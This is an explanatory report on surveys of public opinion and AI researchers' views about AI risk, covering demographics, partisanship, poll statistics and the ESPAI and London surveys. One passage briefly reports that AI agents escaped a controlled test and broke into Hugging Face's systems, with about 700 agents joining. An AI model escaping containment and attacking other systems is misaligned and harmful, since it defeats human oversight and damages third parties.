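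The sample limits how far these results apply. About 93% of the participants used at least one generative AI tool, and most of those users called themselves proficient. Only about 20 people saw each version of each scenario, so the results for each version have a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. Only very large differences between scenarios are therefore meaningful, but a few were that large. For example, everyone who read that classmates had used Waso to write their essays thought this was very likely to happen in real life, while only one person thought the same about a summary that came out as gibberish.

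### Sex, age and education

Researchers usually study who worries more by fitting a statistical model that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. Enock and Margetts did this for worry about chatbot risks in their British survey. Beets, Jansen and colleagues did it in *LLMs for health* (2026) for the perceived risks of asking chatbots about health, using 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel based on a probability sample. Participants imagined having a medical condition and rated ten risks, such as the chatbot leaking private information.

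| Characteristic | Odds of being worried about chatbots, Britain | Perceived risk of health chatbots, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | multiplied by 0.71 | no clear difference |
| Being ten years older | multiplied by 0.88 | no clear difference |
| Having more education | no clear difference | 0.37 higher |
| Using chatbots | multiplied by 0.35 for regular users | no clear difference |
| Being further right politically | multiplied by 0.92 per 10 points on a 100-point scale | 0.36 lower |

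The Dutch figures are differences, in standard deviations, between people with high and low education and between right-wing and left-wing voters. A difference of 0.37 standard deviations is only about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale participants used.

In the British survey, an odds ratio of 0.71 implies that if 73% of women are worried, about 66% of otherwise similar men are. Enock and Margetts found that men also scored about 7 points higher on the 100-point scale from more harm to more good. They suggest that women are more cautious because harms such as online abuse disproportionately affect them. This could explain why the Dutch survey found no gap, since a question about medical advice may not bring those harms to mind, but the surveys differed in too many other ways to show that it does.

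In the United States, the gap in concern about AI between younger and older adults has narrowed. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%, and Pew Research Center describes the two groups as on par. Most of the rise among older Americans had happened by 2023, and concern among those aged 50 to 64 has fallen since then from 59% to 47%. Among adults under 30, concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026.

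Jobs are one likely reason. In the same Pew survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Among people 65 and over, the share rose only from 58% to 63%. Young adults also have most of their working lives ahead of them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers 37 countries, reports that people elsewhere also expect job losses. Young adults are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that they help it, so they may be judging from experience as well as forecasts.

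Younger Americans also use chatbots more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Concern has grown fastest in an age group that uses chatbots heavily, even though regular users tend to be less worried. In the British model, younger people are more worried than older people who use chatbots about equally often. The odds ratio is 0.88 per decade of age, so a 70-year-old has about half the odds of being worried that a 20-year-old has. If 76% of 20-year-olds were worried, about 63% of 70-year-olds with the same habits would be. Frequent use may be keeping young people's worry lower than it would otherwise be, though this kind of model can't establish that.

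Education had no clear effect in Britain, but better educated Dutch people perceived more risk. The British participants had volunteered for online studies, so those without a degree may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Education may also matter more for medical information than for chatbots in general.

### Use, knowledge and trust

Regular chatbot users in Britain tend to worry less, and the link between regular use and enthusiasm is even stronger. Enock and Margetts estimate that regular users had nearly seven times the odds of feeling enthusiastic about chatbots' benefits. In Dutch data, Beets and colleagues found that people who had never used a chatbot saw fewer benefits than users did, but about the same level of risk. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot learns how it can be useful, but very little about whether the company stores her messages safely.

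Knowing about chatbots and using them may have opposite effects on worry. Lee and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Beets and colleagues found no clear relation between AI literacy and perceived risk. However, their participants rated their own skills, and people who overrate themselves may also underrate the risks. A test with right and wrong answers would measure knowledge better.

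Trust should affect how worried people are, because hardly anyone can inspect a model. Users have to judge it partly by the company that made it and the authorities that are supposed to check it. In the Dutch data, people with more trust in public institutions saw more benefits in chatbots but not clearly fewer risks. Beets and colleagues asked about institutions including the army and democracy, but not about AI companies in particular. In Britain, regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots' information, depending on the topic, but someone can trust that information and still distrust the company behind the chatbot.

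### Political party

In the United States, the link between party and worry about AI has changed within a few years. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but in June 2025 the two were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on another measure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to come from chance alone, but it doesn't show how far the parties have moved apart since 2025, because YouGov's question and sample differ from Pew's.

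Trust in regulation has changed similarly. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with about 54% of Democrats. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked that confidence. Confidence in AI companies hardly differed by party in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it.

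The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The Washington Times (2026) links the parties' diverging views of AI companies to the new administration's support for AI and its reversal of earlier federal oversight. People often take cues from politicians they already support, and Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it. On this view, some of the opinions people express about AI reflect their opinion of the president.

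That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because right-leaning people were also less worried in the British and Dutch surveys, and neither country had changed its government in the way the United States had. But the difference between left and right isn't permanent, since American Republicans were the more worried party only a few years ago. A Democrat may also have reasons unrelated to cues. If she thinks AI needs strict rules and the government is removing them, it is consistent for her to become more worried.

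Cue-taking and that kind of reasoning would produce similar poll results. To separate them, a pollster could describe the same AI policy to everyone and tell a random half that the president supports it. If Republicans in that half were less worried than other Republicans, and Democrats in that half were more worried than other Democrats, the cue would be responsible.

### What experiments can show

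Such a test can identify a cause because the researcher assigns people to two groups at random. The groups differ only by chance before the experiment, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from what the researcher did to them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method to test whether warnings of human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, as critics of the pause letter had complained. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how concerned they were about different AI risks.

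Reading headlines about catastrophic risks raised participants' concern about those risks and left their concern about immediate harms roughly unchanged. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. It had plenty of room to fall, since participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms, at least in the short run. Reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years. The evidence also doesn't settle whether such warnings distract governments or newspapers. A person can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one can't spend the same day on the other. Testing for that kind of distraction would require data on how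 legislators and editors spend their time.

In September 2025, Beets and colleagues had Dutch participants imagine asking a chatbot about either physical conditions, such as anaemia, or psychological ones, such as an eating disorder. Each participant considered one condition that is fairly easy to discuss and one that is more sensitive. Neither the type of condition nor its sensitivity made a clear difference to perceived risk, even though the risks they rated included leaked information, which might seem more worrying for a sensitive condition. Participants were slightly less willing to use the chatbot for the more sensitive condition (2.75 versus 2.83 on a five-point scale). People may have a general view of how risky chatbots are that changes little from one topic to another. The nut recipe suggests otherwise, but Li and colleagues had people name a specific consequence, while the Dutch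 participants rated the same ten risks each time.

In Britain, chatbot use is strongly correlated with less worry, but there are at least three possible explanations. People may find through use that chatbots are duller and more helpful than they feared. Worried people may avoid chatbots, so that worry reduces use. Or something else, such as an interest in gadgets or a job that involves a lot of writing, may make people both more likely to use chatbots and less likely to worry. Holding age, sex, education and politics constant doesn't remove the influence of anything the researchers didn't measure.

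The Dutch results give a small hint about the second explanation. When Beets and colleagues considered perceived benefits and risks together, benefits were much more strongly related to people's intention to use a chatbot (0.51 against −0.16, in standard deviations). If fear were the main thing keeping people away, we would expect a stronger relation with perceived risks. But these are correlations too, and intending to use an imaginary chatbot isn't the same as using a real one.

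Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang came closer to a direct test in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those who used it worked faster and wrote better, and both their excitement and their concern about AI rose for a while. So a first encounter with a useful chatbot can make people more worried, perhaps because they see how much of their own job it can do. But ChatGPT was still new to many of the participants in early 2023, so the result doesn't rule out the opposite effect in people who have used a chatbot every week for two years.

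Researchers can't realistically force people to use a chatbot for two years, or forbid it, but they could randomly encourage some people to start. Suppose they gave free subscriptions and lessons to a random half of 2,000 non-users. A year later, 50% of the encouraged half use a chatbot every week and 66% of them are worried, compared with 20% and 69% of the other half. The encouragement raised weekly use by 30 percentage points and lowered worry by 3. If it affected worry only by getting people to use chatbots, then use lowered worry by 3/0.30, or 10 points, among the people who started because of the encouragement.

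The researchers would have to make sure the lessons didn't directly reassure or frighten people, because that would break the assumption. They would also need more people. With 1,000 in each half, the margin of error on the difference in worry is about 4 points, so a 3-point effect could easily be due to chance. Even with 2,000 in each half, the margin would still be about 2.9 points.

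## Whether releases, incidents and warnings change public opinion

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the whole public at once, so nobody can compare people who lived through the release with similar people who didn't. Pollsters can only compare opinion before and after the release, and before and after the incidents and warnings of 2026. American opinion changed a great deal in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The changes in 2026 are smaller, and some could be due to chance.

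### Before and after ChatGPT

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, 38% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share had risen to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld (2023) that this was "a notable shift in public opinion" for an eight-month period. The December survey isn't a true baseline because ChatGPT was already out, but its result was only one point above that of November 2021, so few people can have changed their minds by then.

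Most of the rise in concern seems to have come from what people heard about AI rather than from trying it, since many of those who became concerned probably hadn't used ChatGPT. Only 18% of adults had used it by July 2023. For users to account for the whole 14-point rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to become concerned within eight months. Concern also rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots less than younger people do.

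People had also heard more about AI by the summer, but that alone explains little of the rise in concern. The share who had heard a lot rose by 7 points, to 33%. In December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard only a little (31% against 39%). If both groups had kept their December views, the growth of the first group would have lowered total concern by about half a point. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. Some people moved between the groups, so these aren't changes in the same individuals. Still, the news about AI seems to have become more worrying as well as more plentiful.

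Between the two surveys, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted its testers, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known researchers signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Two surveys can't show how much each event contributed to the 14-point change, so the comparison measures the combined effect of chatbots and warnings about them. People's fear for their own jobs seems a weaker explanation for that year's change, because TechNewsWorld reported that few Americans then expected AI to affect their jobs significantly.

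The share of people who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even as releases became more frequent. If fast release itself raised concern, that share should have kept rising. At 2023's pace of one major release every 73 days, companies would have put out about 14 between August 2023 and June 2026, and the real number was higher. If each had added one percentage point, the share would have reached at least 66%. Perhaps later chatbots shocked people less than the first capable one did. Pew's question could also miss an increase in worry, because people who were already more concerned than excited would give the same answer if they became more concerned.

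The flat total also hides opposite movements by age, as these changes in percentage points from Pew Research Center show:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2022 to 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expecting AI to reduce US jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +13 | +16 | +12 |
| 30–49 | +14 | +4 | +8 |
| 50–64 | +16 | −9 | +3 |
| 65 and over | +16 | 0 | +5 |

In 2023 concern changed by similar amounts in all four age groups, as one would expect if everyone was reacting to the same news. Since 2024 the groups have diverged. The margins of error are wider for one age group than for the whole sample, but a 25-point difference between the youngest adults and those aged 50 to 64 is too large to attribute to chance. General alarm about faster releases would not easily explain why concern fell in one group while it rose in another. Expectations about jobs fit the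 changes somewhat better, although concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 even as slightly more of them expected job losses.

### The events of 2026

Two of the year's main events before July were restrictions on AI models. Anthropic voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos, which some participants in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) took as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. On 12 June, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had already released. Such news may either reassure people, because somebody is willing to restrict a model, or alarm them, because somebody thinks it necessary.

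In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew about it at first. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes several warnings made in September. A researcher publicly quit Anthropic over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Major AI companies themselves called for slower development and more oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed this news.

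In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. These answers came after the warnings, but the warnings didn't necessarily cause them. In May, before the directive and the break-in, YouGov (2026) had found that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast.

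To find an effect, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after. Three American organisations did so in 2026:

| What respondents said | Earlier | Later | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March | 39%, June–July | June directive |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 34%, March | 34%, September | June directive, July break-in, September warnings |
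| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, September | September warnings |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most informative of these surveys because nearly all its respondents took part both times. Among the 1,241 adults who answered in both spring and summer, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true changes compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. The margin of error was 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the comparison of the two full samples. Asking the same people twice is more precise because people who tend to be pessimistic are pessimistic both times, so they don't add to the difference.

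The same people's answers about AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position and 0 would mean no relation. So quite a few people changed their answers, but the changes roughly cancelled out, leaving the overall result stable.

Four months was long enough for the survey to detect a large shift, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points among the same 1,241 people, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The survey found no such shift in general views of AI. Many people may not have noticed the directive, as the share who had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI hardly changed, from 45% in spring to 43% in summer. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

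### Is 36% to 39% a rise?

Lange reported that the 39% in September, from a sample of 1,277 adults, was "up from 36% last month", but doesn't say which of Ipsos's two August polls for Reuters produced the 36%. One ran from 29 July to 3 August, and the other, of 1,215 people, ran from 21 to 24 August (Ipsos, 2026).

Taking the late August poll, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce, is

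√(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) = 0.019,

or 1.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.8 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. Weighting makes the margin slightly larger.

If the 36% came from the other August poll, the answer would probably be much the same. Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people for Reuters in June, and even an August sample of that size would give a margin of 3.0 points. Both percentages are also rounded. The 36% could be anything from 35.5% to just under 36.5%, and the 39% has a similar range, so the measured rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 points.

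Opinion may still have changed. A rise is more likely than a fall, and 3 points is the best single estimate. Pollsters would need about 4,100 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise, so monthly polls of 1,200 will miss most changes of this size. Even two polls of 1,000 would have clearly shown Pew's 14-point rise in 2023.

Lange also noted that 39% was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. This adds little evidence of a rise, because if there were seven monthly readings and opinion never changed, the latest would still be the highest about one time in seven. Only 11% called AI's impact positive, which leaves half of the respondents unsure or not answering. Some of any rise may therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds, rather than from people who liked AI turning against it.

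Similar changes in several polls would be much better evidence. Suppose a second pollster had asked its own question in August and September, with samples of the same size, and also found a 3-point rise. The standard error of the average change would be smaller by a factor of √2, falling from about 1.9 points to about 1.4, and the margin of error would be 2.7 points. Together, the two polls would be evidence of a real rise, though neither is alone. This works only if the polls are independent, each pollster keeps its question the same, and the count includes polls that found no change, which are less likely to make headlines.

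The September polls differ on whether concern about AI was rising. YouGov surveyed Americans from 18 to 21 September and said concerns were "rising quickly". In Britain, YouGov reported increasing worry at the end of a week of warnings about AI. But Quinnipiac University Poll described its figures on AI's harm and good as "little changed" since March, although it asked its questions after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

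These results could all be right. Quinnipiac compared two dates six months apart, so it could miss a fall in worry in early summer followed by a rise in September. Its March poll had 1,397 respondents, which implies a margin of error of roughly 4 points on the change if the September sample was similar, so a true 3-point shift could also be reported as "little changed". And a person who already thought AI would do more harm than good can become more worried without changing that answer. YouGov's respondents may not have stayed more worried, since a poll taken in the week of a warning may measure a reaction that fades by the next month. Asking the same people again after news coverage of the warning has ended would show whether their worry lasted.

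In March, before the summer's directive and break-in, a Quinnipiac University poll had already found that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. Neither event can have caused that increase. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) followed in October, but a single poll taken afterward can't show how much the two events changed opinion.

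### Jobs, data centres, parties and the news

Even if every poll had shown a clear rise in concern, something other than releases, such as fear of unemployment, might have caused it. A weak labour market would make people worry about work even without new chatbot releases. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that 54% of adults were worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier, and that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk.

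However, releases may cause some of the fear about jobs. A person may expect to lose her job because she has seen what the newest model can do, and become more negative about AI as a result. A researcher who compared only people with equal fears about jobs would then miss part of the releases' effect on opinion.

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have become a local grievance. In June, Volcovici and Lange (2026), in *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows*, reported that only 33% of Americans thought building them rapidly was mainly good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that majorities of both parties opposed new ones nearby. But members of the Annenberg panel turned sharply against data centres between spring and summer without turning further against AI, which is evidence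 that data centres are not the main cause of general negativity about AI.

Party politics fits some of the trends better. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI bringing humanity to an end. By 2026 the share had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same releases, so the releases can't explain the difference unless the two groups interpreted them differently. But in the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. The Republican increase is hard to explain by loyalty to a president who wants to build them quickly.

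The parties' positions on AI were also unclear to many voters. When Ipsos asked in May which party had the better approach to AI, 54% didn't know, including about half of Republicans and half of Democrats. Only 27% didn't know when asked about the economy. So if people took cues on AI, they probably took them more from particular politicians or commentators than from the parties.

News coverage is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because most people learn about a break-in or a resignation only from the news. But coverage can increase, and concern could rise with it, even if incidents become no more frequent or serious. Editors may run more stories about AI before an election, as in the autumn of 2026, when data centres were an issue in the midterms. They may also give an incident more space because the last one drew readers.

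A national poll can't separate these explanations, because the whole country is exposed to the possible causes at the same time. In September 2026, Americans heard warnings from researchers, saw new models appear, worried about jobs and watched an election campaign. Asking respondents why they are worried doesn't solve this, since people often give the reason that comes to mind most easily, which may not be what changed their view.

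A survey already under way when an unexpected incident occurs gives a better comparison. People who answer the day before and the day after have experienced nearly the same economy and the same campaign, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the incident. Annenberg's summer survey questioned 652 people from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July. If an incident had occurred between those periods, the comparison would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to detect a shock like that of 2023 but not a change like the one Reuters/Ipsos reported.

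Differences in access between countries offer another opportunity. The June directive cut foreign nationals off from two models that Americans could still use. A pollster who had asked Americans and Britons the same question in early June and again a few weeks later could have compared how answers changed in each country. The comparison would cancel out anything that affected both equally, such as worldwide news of a break-in. It might not cancel out the effect of news about the directive itself, because Britons would have learned that they had lost access and that the US government considered the models dangerous, and either could have changed how they felt about AI.

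## What surveys of AI researchers find

AI researchers build and test the systems under debate, so their views carry extra weight in arguments about risk. In a large 2023 survey, the typical researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. In another large survey, from 2024, only 3% named existential risk as what most worried them about AI. These results are compatible, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. Most of the researchers invited never answered, so it is unclear how well either survey describes AI researchers in general.

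### Whom ESPAI invites, and how

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

For the 2023 round of the survey, the organisers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. This procedure prevents the organisers from picking experts whose opinions they already know, and prevents people from joining through a link forwarded by a friend.

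In the invitation, the organisers described the survey only as being about "the future of AI progress". If they had mentioned extinction, people with strong feelings about it would probably have been more likely to reply. A curious recipient could still work out that the survey would ask about extinction, because the email named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds.

Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. Payment can also broaden the sample, because a researcher with no interest in AI's long-term future may still answer for $50, whereas an unpaid survey depends more on people who want to be heard.

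Most respondents saw only some of the questions, which software assigned to them at random. This keeps the survey short while covering many topics, but it has misled some readers into thinking that respondents skipped questions. For example, only 655 people answered a question about extinction within the next 100 years because the other three-quarters received one of two similar questions instead. Since the assignment was random, the 655 should resemble the full sample, though the margin of error on a percentage grows from about 1.9 points to 3.8.

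In all, 2,778 researchers answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses.

### What researchers said in 2023

Several of the main questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to suppose that such machines will exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The median answers to questions directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

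Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. A respondent would be in this group if they gave, for example, a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 25% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one.

Researchers agreed more widely about less extreme dangers. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Respondents said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%),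 and worsening inequality (71%). Like the public's answers, these ratings mix likelihood with severity.

Researchers had concerns of their own, but 55% of the 671 who were asked said that people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can hold this view and still give extinction a 5% chance if they think the public fears the wrong thing or fears it for bad reasons.

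The researchers were split over how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Many of those who preferred the current rate or a faster one must therefore have wanted this too.

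Opinion on speed may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This isn't directly comparable with the 35%, because the question "Which rate would make you most optimistic?" is about hopes, and a person could answer "slower" while opposing any attempt to enforce a slowdown.

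### Thirteen years closer in fourteen months

ESPAI's best-known result besides the 5% is its forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, showing how the probability rises over the years, and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047. In the 2022 round, about fourteen months earlier, it had reached 50% in 2060. Between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only a year.

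The date more likely moved because of what researchers had seen between the two rounds, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, than because the organisers had widened their invitations from two conferences to six venues. In 2023, the date given by people who had published at the original two conferences differed from everyone else's by only about three months.

Because the forecast moved 13 years in fourteen months, it is a poor guide to the actual date, though the shift is good evidence that expectations changed. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between the last two rounds. Researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner without coming to think it more dangerous. Perhaps they treat the two questions as unrelated, since the question about outcomes already assumes that such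 AI exists. Or perhaps people answer 5% when they mean that the chance is small but not zero.

These results are now three years old. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a page of replies to critics, Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". They were still unpublished in March 2026, when users of the forecasting site Manifold were waiting for the results they needed to settle bets on *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). A review from the following month, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still relied on the 2023 figures.

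### The London survey

Researchers at University College London ran a larger survey than ESPAI, partly in response to it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for the probability of extinction treats AI researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The team asked about attitudes instead.

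The survey team collected 43,325 articles submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 to four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers. These articles had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders, and offered no payment. This group was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and because researchers can post a paper on arXiv without having it accepted by a leading conference.

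| | ESPAI, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | London survey, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Reminders | at least four | two |
| People who opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| People whose answers the team used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Answers used, as a share of emails sent | 14% | 4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. Their results are based on 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those they emailed. ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that didn't work, so the last row of the table is the fairer comparison.

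Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of surveyed researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each and 9% saw more risks. Asked to pick negative effects from a list, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% less social interaction. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

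O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories by hand. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That last figure depends on how the team divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. They put an answer that began "AGI is approaching but we are not ready" under safety, though some readers would have put it under existential risk. The five categories add up to 12%, but one answer could fall into as many as three of them, so the share of researchers with a worry of this general kind is between 4% and 12%. At 12%, it would be as common as malicious use.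 Even then, only a minority of researchers would have raised it, while the four categories about how people use AI together cover nearly a quarter of the answers.

The 3% also does not conflict with ESPAI's 5%, because the London survey did not ask respondents how likely extinction was. A researcher who thinks that AI will almost certainly spread misinformation widely, and has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, may well write "misinformation" when she can name only one thing. ESPAI's respondents also rated false information as the scenario most deserving of concern.

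### The case for putting present harms first

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers and researchers should deal with harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. They say that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come from how people deploy it. The British public picks much the same harms from a list, which they argue gives researchers and the public something to work on together. They also argue that public debate focuses on a few powerful people who talk about extreme promises and threats, and that this may alienate everyone else.

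The survey supports the first part of this argument fairly well, at least for the people who answered. It gives less support to the conclusion, because a ranking of worries doesn't measure the size of the risks, and people may worry most about what they see every week. If the uncertainty that the London team stress means we can't say the chance of catastrophe is 5%, it also means we can't say the chance is close to zero.

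A practical argument supports their conclusion better. Officials can count cases of fraud or discrimination and check whether a rule reduces them, but nobody can check whether a rule has lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. This is a good reason to act on present harms. Whether it is also a reason to stop working on future ones depends on how much the two compete for the same money and attention.

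The answers suggest that hope and fear about advanced AI go together. About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The doubters worried more about hype. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about whether the technology will ever work that well. Tech Brew notes that the team finished its fieldwork before reasoning models arrived, which may have changed some of the doubters' minds.

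### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 ESPAI survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see funding go to careful analysis of each risk than to collecting guesses.

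The data partly answer his complaint about the assumption. Respondents didn't have to assume that such machines will exist to answer the direct questions about extinction, and the median answers to those questions were no lower. Grace also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Neither point addresses his complaint about guesswork.

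If researchers like Dietterich decline to answer because they find the questions alarmist, those who do answer will be more worried than the field as a whole. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part, so his answers count towards the results, but he told Scientific American that he regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would come about.

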